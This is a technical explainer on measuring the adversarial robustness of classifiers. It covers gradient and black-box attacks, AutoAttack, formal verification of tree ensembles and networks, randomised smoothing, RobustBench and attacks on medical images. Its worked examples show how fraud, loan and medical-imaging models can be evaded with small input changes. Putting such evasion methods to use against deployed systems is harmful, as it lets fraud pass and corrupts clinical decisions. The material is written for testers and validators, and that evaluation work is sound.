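The toy model has w = (3, 4), so ‖w‖² = 9 + 16 = 25, and the payment's score is 2. DeepFool's step is −(2/25) × (3, 4) = (−0.24, −0.32). It lowers the score by 0.72 + 1.28 = 2, which brings the payment exactly to the boundary. The step's L2 norm is √(0.24² + 0.32²) = 0.4, the shortest possible distance to the boundary. FGSM's smallest successful change, 0.286 in each field, has a slightly larger L2 norm of 0.404. However, it is the smallest possible change in the L∞ norm, where DeepFool's step measures 0.32.

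DeepFool approximates a neural network as a linear model at the current point, with the gradient as its weights, and takes the step that would reach that model's boundary. It repeats this until the answer changes. The steps tend to end on the boundary itself, so DeepFool then enlarges the total change by 2% to cross it. With more than two classes, it calculates the step towards each rival class and takes the shortest.

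DeepFool only approximates the distance to a curved boundary. Take a model with score 1 − x₁ − 2x₂² and an input at (0, 0), which scores 1. The score has no slope in the x₂ direction there, so DeepFool moves only along x₁ and reaches the boundary at (1, 0), a distance of 1. It then stops because the answer has changed. But the boundary bends towards the input on both sides, and its nearest points, at about (0.25, ±0.61), are only 0.66 away, so DeepFool overstates the distance by about half. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say the method is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, although they believe it usually comes close.

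DeepFool's main advantage is speed. On one CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds per image on a 2015 laptop. An older method based on general-purpose optimisation took more than 50 seconds and found slightly larger changes.

The Carlini-Wagner attack, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced, spends far more computation on getting a small change. It looks for the change δ that minimises

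‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ)

The first term is the size of the change. The second is a penalty that applies until the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. In the version that worked best, g is the gap between the highest competing score and the target class's score, and it is 0 once the target class is ahead. The constant c sets how much the penalty counts.

In the toy model, each unit of length in the best direction lowers the score by 5. If the penalty is the score itself, each unit therefore adds 1 to the total being minimized and subtracts 5c. If c is below 0.2, the total is smallest with no move at all, and the attack fails. If c is above 0.2, the total is smallest at the boundary, at a distance of 0.4. On a real network nobody knows the right value in advance, and if c is too high, the search moves quickly towards the target class but does little to keep the change small. The attack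 therefore lowers c after a success and raises it after a failure, to find the smallest value that works. In the experiments that compared versions of the attack, this took 20 rounds of up to 10,000 steps for each image. For 70% of images, the smallest working c gave a change within 5% of the best one found with any c, and for 98% it was within 30%.

The attack also has to produce a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. Trimming pixels that fall outside this range can disrupt the search or leave it stuck. Carlini-Wagner instead writes each pixel as (tanh(v) + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for every v, and searches over v. It treats brightness as continuous during the search, then rounds to whole levels. Rounding can move an image that only just crossed the decision boundary back over it, so a tester should check the classifier's answer again after rounding.

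Another setting, κ (kappa), controls how far past the boundary the attack goes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes κ as the lead that the target class must have over the runner-up. With κ = 0, even a tiny further change may restore the original answer. A higher κ gives a more reliable adversarial example but requires a larger change, so distances measured with it overstate how far the input is from the boundary.

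The attack aims at a chosen class, so it suits a loan applicant who wants a better grade. To measure the distance to the nearest wrong answer, the tester runs the attack once for each wrong class and keeps the smallest change.

### When there is no gradient

Gradient attacks fail on decision trees. A tree might split applicants by whether their income exceeds $50,000. Raising an income from $40,000 to $41,000 doesn't change the score, so the gradient is 0. At $50,000, the score jumps. Models that add up many trees, such as those built with XGBoost, have the same problem. Models from outside vendors may be neural networks with usable gradients, but the bank or hospital that buys them sees only the outputs.

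In both cases the tester needs black-box attacks. Nicolae and colleagues describe a wrapper in ART for these attacks. It needs only a function that returns predictions, so a validator can connect it to a vendor's ordinary interface.

If the model returns scores, an attack can estimate the gradient by nudging each field up and down and comparing the scores. This takes two queries per field, so each step takes 88 queries for the loan network's 44 numerical fields and two million for a million-pixel image. On a tree, most small nudges don't change the score, so the estimate is usually 0 as well.

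Square Attack does not use gradients, so zero or misleading gradients do not protect a model against it. It proposes a random change within the budget, queries the model, and keeps the change if it increases the model's loss. On images, each proposal alters a square patch at a random position, and the patches get smaller during the search. Squares have no meaning in a loan file, because neighbouring fields are unrelated, so the tester needs another way to propose changes that follows the record's rules.

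Some models return only a final answer, such as "approve" or "decline". Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump still work on these models because they start from an input that already gets the wanted answer. The tester supplies this input, which could be another customer's record or an image full of noise. The attack then moves it towards the original while keeping the wanted answer.

Boundary Attack searches by trial and error. It takes a small random step sideways, then a small step towards the original input, and keeps the new point only if the classifier's answer is still wrong. Each query yields only a yes or no, so progress is slow.

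HopSkipJump chooses its queries more systematically. Suppose the attacker of the toy model starts with a change of (−1, 0), which brings the score to −1.

1. It finds the boundary between this point and the original by repeated halving. A change of (−0.5, 0) leaves the score at 0.5 and the payment flagged, while (−0.75, 0) gives −0.25 and the payment passes. The halving converges on (−0.667, 0), a distance of 0.667.
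2. It tries many tiny random changes around that point and records which ones get the payment flagged. Comparing the two groups shows which way the boundary faces, here the direction (−3, −4).
3. It takes a step in that direction and halves its way back towards the original. With a step of length 0.5, it meets the boundary at about (−0.43, −0.18), a distance of 0.46.

Further rounds bring the estimate closer to the true distance of 0.4. On a more complicated boundary, the result depends on the starting point, and the attack can settle on a part of the boundary that is not the nearest one.

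Black-box tests need many queries. A test that uses 5,000 queries for each of 1,000 inputs would take nearly six days on a vendor interface that handles ten queries per second. Grosse and colleagues found that real attackers usually have less access than this, but a vendor can lift its limits for a validator. Another option is to train a substitute model, use its gradients to create adversarial examples, and submit them to the real model. Nicolae and colleagues note that adversarial examples often transfer between models, at least for images. If they don't transfer, the tester has learned little, since the substitute may have been a poor copy.

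### AutoAttack

Any single attack can fail on a model for reasons unrelated to how far away the boundary is. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks into one test, AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, looking for any wrong answer.
- Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which looks for the smallest change, also aimed at nine classes in turn.
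- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

Each run of the three gradient attacks has 100 steps. An input counts as robust only if it withstands all four attacks.

One network shows why it helps to combine different attacks. It classified 79.3% of clean images correctly. Auto-PGD reduced this to 40.0% with cross-entropy and 32.3% with DLR, while FAB did not succeed on any image. Square Attack, which does not use the network's internals, reduced it to 20.4%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%. When a black-box attack beats white-box attacks by this much, the gradients are probably misleading, and the white-box results are a poor measure of the model's robustness.

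Each of the four attacks did much worse than the best of them on at least one of the 49 models without random components. The largest gap in robust accuracy was almost 12 percentage points for Auto-PGD with DLR, 59 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. A tester who used only Auto-PGD with cross-entropy could have reported a robust accuracy of 89% for a model that another attack broke completely.

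AutoAttack also has no settings to tune. A well-known 2019 checklist, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises, includes adapting attacks to each defence, using several different kinds, and verifying that they have run long enough. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow such advice could get it wrong, because choosing good settings for each new model takes skill. With fixed settings, two testers should get nearly the same result, and a developer can't make a model look better by choosing weak settings. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than originally reported for all but one of the 49 models, which helped make it the usual minimum test for image classifiers. Croce and Hein also recommend it as a minimum, and do not describe it as the strongest possible attack.

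### Which attacks come closest to the true minimum

Cinà and colleagues ranked attacks by optimality, their measure of how close an attack comes to the best curve found, under the limit of 2,000 passes per image. To get distances from attacks with a fixed budget, such as Auto-PGD, they doubled the budget after a failure and halved it after a success, then narrowed it down. The table shows the top attack in each norm on CIFAR-10, followed by three classic attacks. The run times are useful only for comparison.

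| Attack | Norm | Optimality | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | L0 | 98.4% | 292 |
| PDPGD | L1 | 93.2% | 280 |
| DDN | L2 | 92.9% | 278 |
| Auto-PGD, aimed at several classes | L∞ | 97.6% | 626 |
| FGSM | L∞ | 62.9% | 8 |
| DeepFool (Foolbox version) | L2 | 40.6% | 21 |
| Carlini-Wagner | L∞ | 62.5% | 2,314 |

Three of the attacks, including DDN, are newer and search directly for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. DDN allows a larger change after a step that fails to alter the answer and a smaller one after a step that succeeds, so it crosses the decision boundary repeatedly, at points closer and closer to the original input. Auto-PGD tied with DDN in the L2 norm but took two and a half times as long. None of the top attacks used a fixed step size.

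The limit on passes puts Carlini-Wagner at a disadvantage. Most versions take 10,000 steps for each value of c by default, but Cinà and colleagues had to fit the whole search into 2,000 passes. Its score shows that it is inefficient, but it might do much better with the computation its inventors intended. DeepFool also scored low, but more passes would not help it, because it stops at the first change of answer and used only about 500 of its 2,000 passes.

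No single attack found the smallest change on every image, which suggests combining attacks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built combinations of smallest-change attacks with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. A program added attacks, or extra steps for an attack, by choosing whichever option brought the largest gain per pass on 17 image models. They then compared the combinations with AutoAttack on 13 other models.

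With 12,000 passes, the new combinations came at least as close to the best known curve as AutoAttack on all 13 models in the L1 norm, 12 in L2 and 10 in L∞. This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the best known curve comes from the same pool of attacks and the researchers had to estimate AutoAttack's curve from ten budgets. Robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual budgets is a fairer test. On average, it was 1.5 percentage points lower under the new combinations than under AutoAttack in L2, and 0.2 points higher in L∞. The largest difference in L2 was on an ImageNet model, whose robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new combination. AutoAttack is therefore close to the best known attacks in L∞ but can overstate robustness by several points in L2.

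The number of passes AutoAttack needs depends on the model. In the L∞ norm it ranged from 192 per image for a model that failed at once to 6,691 for one of the most robust, because later attacks only need to run on the images that earlier ones failed on. Scionis and colleagues suggest that a validator comparing a new model with an established one can save passes by first running the 4,000-pass test on the new model. If the new model's curve already lies below the established model's 12,000-pass curve, the validator can reject the new model, because more passes cannot raise its curve. This reasoning holds for the measured curves, but a stronger attack might lower the established model's curve too, and even reverse the order.

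Both comparisons cover only gradient attacks on image classifiers. Scionis and colleagues warn that their combinations do not properly test models with misleading gradients or with parts that have no gradient. Neither study ranks attacks on models made of decision trees, so a bank with such a model cannot use them to find out which attack comes closest.

### What a report has to state

Like Auto-PGD (APGD), the name AutoAttack covers different tests. According to the *art.attacks.evasion* documentation page, the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) runs PGD, two versions of Auto-PGD, DeepFool and Square Attack by default. It omits FAB, and its attacks do not aim at particular classes unless the tester asks for it. Its default budget is 0.3, almost ten times the 8/255 that is common for CIFAR-10.

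The original code can also perform worse than a library's version. On ImageNet under the L2 norm, Auto-PGD's original code had an optimality of 36.2%, while AdvLib's version reached 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used cross-entropy loss by default and AdvLib used DLR loss, which probably explains much of the gap.

For another tester to reproduce a robustness figure, the report needs to state:

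- The exact version of the model, with its preprocessing, decision threshold and any random component. For models with a random component, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradient calculations at each step and repeated the whole test five times.
- Which inputs the tester used, and not only how many. Cinà and colleagues store a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of every image so that others can confirm they have the same ones.
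- The norm, the budget and the scale of the inputs, preferably with results for several budgets. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking.
- The attacker's goal: any wrong answer or a particular one, and how many target classes the attack tried.
- The attack, the library and its version, and the loss.
- The number of steps, the step size or the rule that sets it, the starting points, the number of restarts, the random seed, and any limit on passes or queries.
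- For smallest-change attacks, the κ setting, any enlargement of the final step, the number of search rounds, and whether the tester rounded the result to valid values before checking the answer.
- Whether the attack returned the best change it found or just the last one. Many implementations return the last, which can be larger than an earlier success.
- For a vendor's model, the dates of the test and the exact form of the output. The vendor may replace the model without notice, and scores rounded to whole numbers hide the small improvements that Square Attack relies on.

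## What can be proved about a model

Attacks give only an upper bound on the minimal adversarial distance. Formal verification gives a lower bound by proving that no change up to a stated size alters the classifier's answer on a given input. When the two bounds are equal, the tester knows the exact distance.

Certified accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no change up to ε alters the prediction. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under attack.

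### Exact answers for tree ensembles

A decision tree compares one field at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. The comparisons on the way to a leaf confine each field to an interval, so the inputs that reach the leaf fill a box. A tree ensemble, such as an XGBoost model, adds up the numbers from one leaf in each tree. There are finitely many combinations of leaves, so a program can in principle check them all, even though the number of possible inputs is infinite.

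Suppose a two-tree model flags a payment as fraud when the trees' outputs sum to more than 0. Both input fields run from 0 to 1.

| Tree | Leaf | Inputs that reach it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | x₁ above 0.4 | +3 |
| 1 | B | x₁ at most 0.4 | −1 |
| 2 | C | x₁ at most 0.6, x₂ above 0.2 | +2 |
| 2 | D | x₁ at most 0.6, x₂ at most 0.2 | −2 |
| 2 | E | x₁ above 0.6 | −2 |

A payment at (0.5, 0.5) reaches leaves A and C and scores 5, so the model flags it. There are six combinations to check:

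| Leaves | Total | Smallest L∞ change that reaches them |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 5 | 0 |
| A and D | 1 | 0.3 |
| A and E | 1 | just over 0.1 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.1 |
| B and D | −3 | 0.3 |
| B and E | −3 | impossible |

B and E together would let the payment through, but x₁ can't be below 0.4 and above 0.6 at once. The only remaining pair is B and D, so the exact distance is 0.3, reached when the fraudster lowers x₁ to 0.4 and x₂ to 0.2. An attack that changed only one field would fail, because every such change leaves the total at 1 or more.

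A hundred trees with 16 leaves each have 16^100 combinations, so real models need a more efficient search. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every ensemble. They then turned it into an integer program with a 0-or-1 variable for each comparison, such as "x₁ is at most 0.4", and another variable for each leaf. Linear constraints keep the comparisons consistent, select one leaf per tree and require the total to cross the threshold. A standard solver looks for the smallest change, discarding groups of combinations that cannot improve on the best one found so far. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that the solver can minimise any linear objective, so a tester could replace the norm with the attacker's cost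 of making each change.

Kantchelian and colleagues applied this to models that distinguish a handwritten 2 from a 6. Their boosted trees and random forest had test errors of only 0.25% and 0.20%, yet under every norm, they could be made to misclassify an image with smaller changes than any other model. The neural network's distances came from attacks and may be too large, which makes that comparison slightly unfair to the trees. But the linear models, whose distances were exact, also did better than the trees.

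Exact solutions can take too long on large models, so *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) recasts the problem as a graph. Each leaf is a point, and a line joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to each other. If every two boxes in a set overlap, they all share a common region, which is not always true of circles. A clique with one leaf from every tree therefore always corresponds to a real input.

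The quickest bound ignores the lines and adds up the lowest leaf within reach in each tree. In the example, B and E come within reach just above 0.1 and add up to −3, so this bound proves safety only up to 0.1. Chen and colleagues tighten it by merging trees in small groups and keeping only the combinations whose boxes overlap. Merging the two example trees eliminates the combination of B and E and gives the exact value, 0.3. With hundreds of trees, the tester can stop merging at any stage and still have a valid lower bound.

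Chen and colleagues compared three figures on the same boosted-tree models: distances from an attack that sees only final answers, exact distances from the integer program, and their own lower bounds. These are average L∞ distances, with every field scaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Attack | Exact | Proved lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.221 | 0.210 | 0.208 |
| Diabetes | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.042 |
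| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 |
| Webspam | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 |

The attack's estimate was 5% above the exact distance on the breast cancer data and 35 times the exact distance on webspam. When the researchers trained the webspam model to resist worst-case changes, the exact distance grew twentyfold, to 0.015, but the attack's estimate less than doubled. On HIGGS, computing the exact distance took 68 minutes per record, while computing the lower bound took 1.3 seconds.

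Verification tools usually have a time limit. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes two tools that return one of three results: an adversarial example, a proof that none exists, or a timeout. A tester has to count timeouts as unproved, and they may be most common on the most robust models. After Kantchelian and colleagues hardened their boosted trees against attacks, the solver had not finished after a day.

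### Interval bounds for neural networks

For a neural network, which has no leaves to list, a verifier can calculate bounds on the scores. Interval bound propagation starts from the lowest and highest value that each input can take within the budget, then calculates a lower and upper bound for every unit, layer by layer, up to the final scores. The proof succeeds if the lower bound on the right class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score.

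Interval bound propagation is fast, but its bounds are loose. Suppose a network has two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁), and flags a payment when h₁ − h₂ is above 0. A payment at (1, 0.3) scores 0.3. If each input can change by up to 0.2 (an L∞ budget of 0.2), h₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.7 and h₂ between 0.8 and 1.2, so the method computes a lowest possible score of 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3. The true minimum is 0.1, because the score in this range equals x₂. The computed bound is too low because it uses x₁ = 0.8 in h₁ and x₁ = 1.2 in h₂. The method therefore returns "unknown", although no change within the budget would stop the payment being flagged.

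Complete verifiers resolve such cases by splitting the problem into smaller parts and bounding each one more tightly. The time this takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Developers can also use certified training, which trains the network to have tight bounds.

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) used AutoAttack to find an upper bound on robust accuracy and a complete verifier to find a lower bound for the same image networks. The perturbation budgets are in the L∞ norm. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs with more classes than CIFAR-10.

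| Test | Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | adversarial | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | certified | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | certified | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | adversarial | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | certified | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

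With certified training, the proof and attack figures differ by no more than about 3 percentage points, so the true figure is nearly settled. With adversarial training, the proof figure is about 0%, so the gap is as wide as the attack figure. The verifier failed to prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, and the researchers stopped there, so the "about 0%" does not show that these networks are weak.

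The gap also varies between methods of certified training. In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the rival method CC-DIST scored 70.0% under AutoAttack and 59.8% certified, while the new method scored 68.4% and 65.2%. Each network's true robust accuracy lies between its two scores, and because these ranges overlap, the results don't show which network is more robust.

Tight proofs require giving up accuracy. At 8/255, the certified network's accuracy on clean images was 20 percentage points lower than the adversarially trained network's. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that progress at larger budgets like this one has stalled and that older methods are still competitive. They also found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images, which inflates published results. Checking the networks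 from a single method took 1,311 hours of computation, although a shorter time limit cut this to 208 hours without changing the comparison.

### Bounded slopes and added noise

A limit on how steeply a score can change can also be used to prove that a decision is robust. In the toy payment model from the previous section, the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b changes by at most 5 per unit of L2 distance. This maximum is called the score's Lipschitz constant. If a payment scores 2, no change smaller than 2/5 = 0.4 can flip the decision, and 0.4 is also the payment's exact distance from the decision boundary.

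Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid limit on the slope of a network with many layers, but the limit is often too high to be useful. For example, ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a limit of 1,024. Researchers therefore design networks in which every layer has a constant of 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on these designs, notes that computing a certificate then takes only one pass through the network.

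Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, because it needs only the answers. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer cannot change within an L2 radius of

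R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common answer, p_B is the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With two classes the formula reduces to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of an X-ray "critical". The true probability could be slightly lower than 90%, so the tester uses a lower confidence limit, which is 89.7% for a 0.1% chance of error. Φ⁻¹(0.897) is 1.26, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.26 = 0.63. At that distance, even the least favourable classifier consistent with these counts would return "critical" for half the noisy copies. The number of samples also caps the radius at about 1.9, which is what the formula gives if all 100,000 copies are labelled "critical".

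The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original, so a hospital would have to use the smoothed version. In the 2019 experiments, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. An ordinary prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can alter an input to make the vote too close.

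*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the current best methods for the L2 norm. Certified accuracy on ImageNet has risen considerably:

- In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0.
- Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, reached 74% and 64% by removing most of the noise before classification. They tested only 100 images, so the 95% interval around 74% runs from about 65% to 83%.
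- Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, reached 22.4% at radius 1.0 with a Lipschitz network of two billion parameters. This guarantee has no chance element, but clean accuracy was only 41.0%.

A radius of 1.0 is small for a photograph. It lets an attacker change 1,000 pixels by 8 out of 255 brightness levels each, or a single pixel from black to white.

### CLEVER and the dispute over it

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the CLEVER score, which estimates the classifier's steepest slope near an input instead of proving a limit on it. The tester draws batches of random points around the input and records the steepest slope in each batch. The tester then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the steepest slope anywhere nearby. The score is the classifier's margin divided by this estimate. IBM's toolbox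 includes the score. Readers sometimes mistake it for a guarantee because the underlying formula is a lower bound.

Ian Goodfellow objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) that CLEVER's estimated lower bound may exceed the true distance. In the toy payment model, the slope is 5 everywhere, so CLEVER gives the correct distance of 0.4. If the developer rounds each field to two decimals before scoring, the slope becomes 0 almost everywhere, and random samples practically never hit the rounding points where the model's output jumps. CLEVER's estimate then rises to whatever maximum the tester has set, although a change of about 0.4 still gets the payment through. The gradient attacks that CLEVER was meant to complement have the same weakness.

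Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that the tester can replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation when calculating slopes. In the example, this restores the slope of 5 and the score of 0.4. The method works when the tester knows which step hides the slope and can replace it, but not when training itself has produced a network with misleading slopes. Even on an ordinary network, the score remains an estimate, because the sample can miss a small steep region. CLEVER also does not work on tree ensembles, for the same reason that gradient attacks fail on them.

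### Probabilistic robustness

Another family of measures estimates the share of inputs near a given one that the model misclassifies. The tester draws random changes within the budget and counts the failures. Cohen and colleagues mention a technique by Webb and others (2019) that estimates this share with fewer samples. They did not use it, because it seemed to lack formal guarantees.

The share of random changes that flip a decision can be tiny even when an attacker could flip it easily. Suppose the earlier model, which adds up 44 standardised fields, scores a record 2 above the threshold. Random changes of up to 0.1 per field flip the decision less than once in ten million draws, but an attacker who lowers every field by 0.1 flips it on the first try. The model's probabilistic robustness on this record is above 99.99999%, while its robust accuracy at the same 0.1 limit is 0%.

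Probabilistic robustness is the right measure for chance errors, such as typing mistakes or scanner noise, if the random changes tested resemble the real errors. Randomised smoothing also counts answers on noisy copies of an input, but it provides a guarantee because it replaces the classifier with one that decides by majority vote over those copies.

### Proofs for tabular decisions

A proof holds only for its stated norm and budget, which may not match the threat model. An L∞ budget of 0.05 on a loan file covers small changes to credit bureau entries but excludes a 30% overstatement of income. The proof may fail because of a change no applicant can make, or succeed without covering a likely one. Proofs also don't carry over between norms. Kantchelian and colleagues hardened their boosted trees against changes to a few pixels (L0), and the model became easier to fool under the L1, L2 and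 L∞ norms.

For tree ensembles, the tester can replace the norm with limits that match the threat model more closely. The method of Chen and colleagues accepts any box, so each field can have its own range and some can stay fixed. If the fraudster in the two-tree example can change x₁ but not x₂, the reachable totals are 5, 1 and 1, and the model flags the payment for every value of x₁. Under the L∞ norm, which lets both fields change, the same payment has a distance of 0.3. The integer program also accepts rules that link fields, such as a rule that exactly one of several categories applies.

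Even with a well-chosen box, a proof shows only that the model's answer stays the same within the box, and that answer may be wrong. Each proof covers one record and one version of the model, so a certified accuracy of 78% on test records is only an estimate for next year's applicants. ISO/IEC 24029, the international standard on the robustness of neural networks, includes formal methods, but the tester still has to choose what to prove.

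Such proofs may not be feasible for newer tabular models. TabPFN is a large network, trained once on synthetic tables, that classifies new records using a labelled dataset supplied with them. Scholten (2026), in *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks*, used attacks because formal verification was considered to need too much computation for large models. On breast cancer records, TabPFN withstood direct gradient attacks much better than the simpler logistic regression and support vector machines, but it misclassified almost all adversarial examples made for those models. The same pattern appeared on spam data and less clearly on two other datasets. With no proven lower bound on TabPFN's robustness, only the examples made for other models showed that the direct attacks had overstated it. A bank that chooses TabPFN over boosted trees may therefore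 leave its validators without a proof to check attack results against.

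## Experiments on image classifiers and what re-testing changed

Without a proof, a robustness figure is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. For more than a decade, researchers have published defences for image classifiers and then broken many of those defences with better attacks.

### RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that gives published image classifiers the same test so that readers can compare their scores. Each adversarial ranking uses a fixed dataset, norm and budget, and the maintainers run AutoAttack on every model. They also accept results from attacks tailored to a particular model, and aim to show the lowest accuracy any attack has reached. By 2021, when the paper *RobustBench* appeared, the leaderboard covered more than 120 models.

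According to the project's description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, RobustBench only accepts models that have generally non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and do not run an optimisation loop, meaning a search on each input before answering. Models that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without being much more robust. A good AutoAttack score is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a model that RobustBench's rules would exclude.

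The table shows the leader in each ranking as of March 31, 2025, when the project's files were last changed, according to Ecosyste.ms. Bunzel noted in *VanillaBench* (2026) that the newest model on the leaderboard in July 2026 still dated from 2024, so the list was probably still current then. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes instead of 10.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
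|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Ordinary, undefended networks score 0% on both the CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet tests. According to RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* page, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 65.87% in late 2020. It has since risen by about 8 percentage points, but attacks still succeed on more than a quarter of the images. Small gaps between adjacent models in the ranking mean little. On ImageNet, for example, the top two models differ by six images out of 5,000.

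Making a classifier more robust also lowers its accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared 186 RobustBench models with undefended ones. At the L∞ budgets in the table, the defended models averaged 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than undefended models of the same or a similar design, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The ten most robust ImageNet models averaged 13 points below the best undefended model, which reached 91.0%.

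The leading robust ImageNet model has a clean accuracy of 78.62%, compared with 76.52% for the undefended ResNet-50 on the same list, because it uses a larger and newer design. A developer could use this comparison to claim that robustness involved no loss of clean accuracy. Bunzel proposes reporting the clean accuracy of an undefended model next to that of the defended one.

Adversarial training can also make a model worse at handling natural changes to images. In one example from the project's description, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 heavily fogged CIFAR-10 images, while three adversarially trained networks correctly classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of distortion, so fog may be an unusually bad case. A hospital that trains a classifier to resist attacks would still have to re-test it on grainy images or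 images from a new scanner.

### Attacks on medical images

Concern about medical classifiers goes back to *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson et al., *Science*, 2019). Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, credits it with the first systematic account of such attacks across several areas of medicine. An attacker with only partial knowledge of the model and its data could succeed with changes that a clinician would not notice.

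In later experiments, very small changes to images greatly reduced accuracy. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites tests in which changes within a budget of 0.004 cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI scans. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.004 is about one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, or an eighth of the CIFAR-10 budget.

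*Trustworthy AI for medical decisions* cites a study of a vision transformer, a common type of image network, whose accuracy on medical images fell from 90.1% to 27.38% under the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack. A stronger attack would probably have lowered it further. After adversarial training, the model reached 96.61%. If that figure refers to attacked images, the defended model did better under attack than the original did on clean images, and someone should repeat the test with a stronger attack before anyone relies on the result.

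Medical images may be easier to attack than photographs. According to *LatAtk*, Ma and others found that smaller changes were enough to fool the classifier. One suggested reason, cited in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, is that scans are highly standardised and their background features overlap with those of the part that matters. Ma and others also found that the altered images were easy to detect, because the attacks changed large areas outside the lesion.

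Some newer attacks need less work per image. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, researchers trained a single faint pattern that can be added to any microscope image to attack pathology foundation models. These large networks convert an image into a list of numbers, called features, for smaller classifiers to use. The researchers adjusted the pattern to make the altered image's features differ as much as possible from the original's. They first tested it on 100,000 image patches of colorectal cancer and normal tissue. An attacker with such a pattern would not have to run a search for each patient or know which small classifier the hospital had added.

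Another approach sets no limit on pixel changes. The attack in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images from a text prompt. It adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt until the classifier mislabels the resulting X-ray, without changing either network. The researchers tested the attack on classifiers for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and for several diseases at once. They concluded that people and classifiers can read the same image differently in ways that matter clinically.

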